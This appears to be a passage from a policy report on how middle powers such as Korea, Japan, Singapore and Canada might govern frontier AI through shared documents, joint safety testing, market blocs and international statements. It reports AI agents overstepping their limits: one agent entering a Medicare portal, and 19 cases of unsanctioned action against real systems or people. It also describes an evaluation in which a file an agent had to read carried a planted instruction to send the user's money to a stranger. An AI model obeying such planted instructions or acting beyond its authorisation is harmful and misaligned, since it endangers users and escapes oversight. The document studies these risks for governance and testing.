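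| Summary of risks from models used inside the company | California | The state's emergency services office |
| Incident notice | California, New York and the EU | The regulator; California will publish only a yearly anonymous summary |

Even a regulator with weak powers can use the public documents. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help people with biological weapons, and its latest transparency report doesn't mention such a test. Korea's science ministry can't fine a company for refusing to hand over documents, but it could ask about the omission in public and alert California's attorney general, who can fine the developer up to $1 million. Canada's bank supervisor could tell banks to read the report before they buy from the developer.

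Incident notices are a bigger problem. California's emergency services office may pass them to the federal government, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. Many incidents would not produce a notice. California's law was in force in June 2026, when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, but nobody was hurt, so OpenAI probably had nothing to report there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither California's rules nor the EU's require developers to report near misses or add up related small incidents.

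Researchers also disagree about whether strict rules in one place make products safer elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. Christoph argues that European privacy law spread because firms rebuilt their data systems to meet it and had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries, whereas an AI firm can sell the same model everywhere and write the full paperwork only for Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

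They can both be right, because they are talking about different things. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for nerve agents, Koreans get the refusals too. They don't get the report showing how often the refusals fail. (Filters that a developer runs around a model are easier to vary by country.)

A middle power could close much of this gap with a short rule requiring developers that sell in its market to give it whatever they send to EU or California authorities about the same model, on the same day. The documents would already exist, so complying would take almost no extra work, and a threat to leave the market over the rule would be hard to believe. Developers would object that more copies mean more leaks. That is a fair concern for documents that describe a model's weaknesses, so the ministry would have to show that it can keep them confidential.

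The borrowed rules can also disappear. Congress could override the state laws, and the EU has already postponed part of its AI Act. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks the conditions that once let Europe regulate foreign technology companies no longer exist.

### What the safety institutes have tested together

The institutes' network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has published three joint tests.

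| Test | Models | What the institutes examined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | Whether institutes get matching results on public science and mathematics questions |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in the language strand | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages; a separate strand on cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Six anonymous models, some of them as judges | Whether AI agents leak data or commit fraud, in nine languages; how to measure agents' hacking ability |

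Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* says the 2024 test was meant to work out methods, not to produce new safety results. One of the test's three benchmarks was a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the February 2025 test, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institutes wanted to know whether a model that seems safe in English is also safe in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how people checked an AI judge's verdicts in each language.

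The July 2025 test was the largest. In its fraud and data-leak strand, two models acted as agents with simulated tools, so nothing they did had real effects. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, and the agent passed if it ignored the instruction. The rest were innocent but careless, such as a request to post some tweets from a file when one of them contained a password, and the agent passed if it left out the password or asked the user what to do.

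The agents did badly. The larger model's best pass rate in any language was about 57% and the smaller one's was about 35%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best rate in the earlier tests of plain conversation was about 99%. The models and questions were different, so the size of the drop means little, but the drop is a warning against assuming that a polite chatbot will make a safe agent. Overall, the agents were only slightly safer in English than in the other languages, and for some kinds of task they were less safe in English.

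The AI judges did badly too. One disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. If all of the better judge's disagreements were on the lenient side, it would pass a model on 63 tasks out of 100 when humans passed it on 40. A regulator can't yet base a legal duty on a score like that. Human reviewers who read Korean or Japanese are therefore still needed, and the smaller members can supply them.

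The cybersecurity strand produced advice that a new institute could use immediately. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly helped either model. The simulated computers had faults in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so a tester who didn't check for faults could wrongly conclude that a model was harmless.

No developer is known to have changed a model because of any of these tests. The anonymity in the last test makes such changes hard to trace and removes the embarrassment that might have prompted them. But the tests were never meant to change models, and the network is too slow at present to do that well. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who designs and runs such tests, found no published exercise after July 2025, so the published exercises cover no model released since then. The United States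 did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, though it is still a member of the network. Most recently, the network completed a guide to best practice in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

The four countries contributed unequally to the July 2025 joint tests. Singapore's institute ran the tests on fraud and leaks, and Korea's ran some variations. Japan's and Canada's mostly translated, checked the reviewers' labels or read transcripts. Britain, Australia and the EU ran the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU's part. Translating is valuable, but an institute has to run hacking tests to learn how.

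### Pooling markets

A bloc would work by changing the sum that a developer does before it leaves. The imaginary company with $60 million a year in profit from one country might leave over a $10 million rule that ten other countries were likely to copy. If all eleven agree on one rule and one report, the cost stays close to $10 million. If they also agree that a developer that refuses one of them loses access to all, leaving costs

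11 × $60 million = $660 million

To act together, countries would need to agree on which models to cover, require the same documents, accept each other's tests, and promise a joint response if a developer refuses to comply. The combined economies of Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada are less than a third the size of the American economy, so they would need other countries to join. With the EU they would come close to matching it, but the EU already has a law and would expect the rest to adopt something like it.

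The weak part of a bloc is its members' promise to act together. If Korea suspended a model and Japan didn't, Korean companies would lose business to Japanese ones, and each member would be tempted to attract developers by being more lenient. A developer could offer one government a data centre to stay out. Washington could use tariffs to press a government to do the same, and Canada gave up its digital services tax within days when Washington broke off trade talks over it. A bloc also can't withhold its market from people who only download a model, and it would not have prevented the American export order of June 2026.

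The four countries don't agree on what to regulate. Korea uses a compute threshold and two other conditions, Japan's outline starts from capability, and Singapore has no legal category. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in 20 middle-power jurisdictions and found that only 22% are in binding law. Outside the EU, they found no law requiring developers to have their models evaluated. Most members would need to pass a law before there could be a common market rule.

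### Pooling computers, or waiting for Washington and Beijing

Some researchers would rather countries build AI models together than combine their power to refuse them. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", a group of mid-sized economies centred on Europe, jointly build frontier models. It says that existing and planned data centres could supply enough computing in the next few years, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. AMC Insights (2026) supports the same idea on political grounds. It argues that a country that adopts foreign models can lose access whenever the supplier chooses, and one that holds back may fall behind permanently, so the remaining choice is to build its own models with partners.

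The June shutdown strengthened that argument, and a government that owns a laboratory doesn't have to ask it for access. But the figure on researchers is based on origin, and many of them work for American companies that pay very well. The *Blueprint* concedes that keeping up would probably take much more investment. Most of the chips would be American designs, which Washington can stop exporting. A new frontier laboratory would also create frontier risk, and the partners would be regulating their own investment, as Korea's science ministry does now on a smaller scale.

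*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives smaller countries much less to do. Under this draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the advance towards AI far beyond human ability. They would be the first members of its governing council, which other countries with leverage might join later. The draft keeps the council small so that it can decide quickly. This is a realistic approach given who trains the models, and two governments are easier to bring together than twenty. But the plan also depends on two rivals wanting it, and a middle power can do little more than try to persuade them.

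Among the more modest proposals, the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a transatlantic forum where governments and regulators could settle disputes like the June one before they recur. Chatham House, in an analysis that Schwab and colleagues cite, expects real coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis.

### From Seoul to Paris

Governments and companies have so far agreed only on voluntary promises. Korea and Britain hosted the May 2024 summit at which 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Naver and Samsung were among the Korean signatories, and Cohere signed from Canada. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, including the point at which a risk would be intolerable, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the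 risk below that point.

By spring 2025 about a dozen of the 20, including Naver and Cohere, had published a framework, according to the American evaluation group METR. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, was not on METR's list. It later released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was as good at hacking as February's frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on time but missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it finished in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety details weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

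That is a mediocre record, though better than one might expect from a promise with no penalty for breaking it. It is hard to say how much of it the summit caused, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written frameworks before it. Each company also set its own limits, so "intolerable" can mean different things at companies selling similar models.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in Seoul that they would work on shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the summit ended without any. Two joint statements followed in autumn 2026, and the four countries did not all take the same position on them.

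| | Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korea | Signed | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Japan | Signed | Not on the list | Signed |
| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Not on the list |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Canada signed every statement, although its own proposed AI law failed. Korea has the strongest law in force among the four countries but is not listed as a signatory to either 2026 statement. Both statements were open to later signatures, so Korea may still join.

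The September statement came from Finland and Norway, and the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed it. The statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), goes further than the Paris text. It calls for compulsory testing before release, with enough access for qualified outsiders, and for shared reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore a new institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport and communications minister said a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the call.

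President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, making nine states, but listed only nine companies, omitting the Tokyo developer Sakana AI without explanation. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

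Developers promised to include ways to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Korea's Article 32 and Japan's outline probably don't cover training or internal use. The signatories will also publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them judge what is appropriate. The signatories see value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The text has no deadlines, penalties or common risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth, Stanciuc reported.

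### More statements, or a start?

Critics of joint action can point to the agreements that already exist. The G7's Hiroshima code of 2023, the Seoul commitments, the Singapore Consensus, and the Helsinki and Paris texts cover much of the same ground, and none carries penalties, so a government can sign one and tell voters it has acted. Leicht argues that outside attempts to constrain frontier developers were always marginal and are now counterproductive. He wants middle powers to concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. Schwab and colleagues provide some evidence for doubts about joint action, having found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings.

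Some of these promises did later become law, however. Developers were already publishing frameworks when California's legislators noticed how uneven they were and made them compulsory. Practitioners cited by Schwab and colleagues expect more voluntary practices to become shared tests, and then something that works like regulation. But California could enforce its law, which makes it a weaker precedent for Singapore.

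Smaller countries would probably gain most from sharing tests and incident reports, mainly because they don't need anyone's permission to do so. Institutes can download an open-weight model the day it appears, divide the work and share the results. Britain could run the network attack test while Korea and Japan check the model's refusals in their own languages. Open-weight models are also what the four countries' rules handle worst. Closed models are harder to test jointly because institutes that get early access from a developer usually can't pass on what they see. Access also has to produce useful results, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure this once companies let evaluators in.

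The case for sharing incident reports is similar. An agent that gets past the blocks on one country's health portal may try another's the next week, and a warning takes very little effort to send. Britain's institute has already counted 19 cases in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. The four governments could agree now on a one-page form and an officer on call at night in each capital, an arrangement Australia lacked in June. Korea would supply the most reports under its 24-hour rule, if any model ever qualifies, and Australia's planned law could add more. The governments couldn't share reports that their own laws keep confidential without amending a few statutes.

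The dispute should be fairly easy to settle by watching what happens. The statement will have been worth signing if the Paris repository holds comparable results on named, current models by the end of 2027, but CeSIA will have been right if the repository is empty or full of old benchmarks. The network would show its value by publishing a joint test of a model within weeks of release and getting a developer to fix a problem it found. To judge incident sharing, somebody could count how many governments hear about the next serious incident from another government before they read about it in a company's blog post. A market bloc needs a harder test, which is whether any other country acts when a developer refuses one country's demand.
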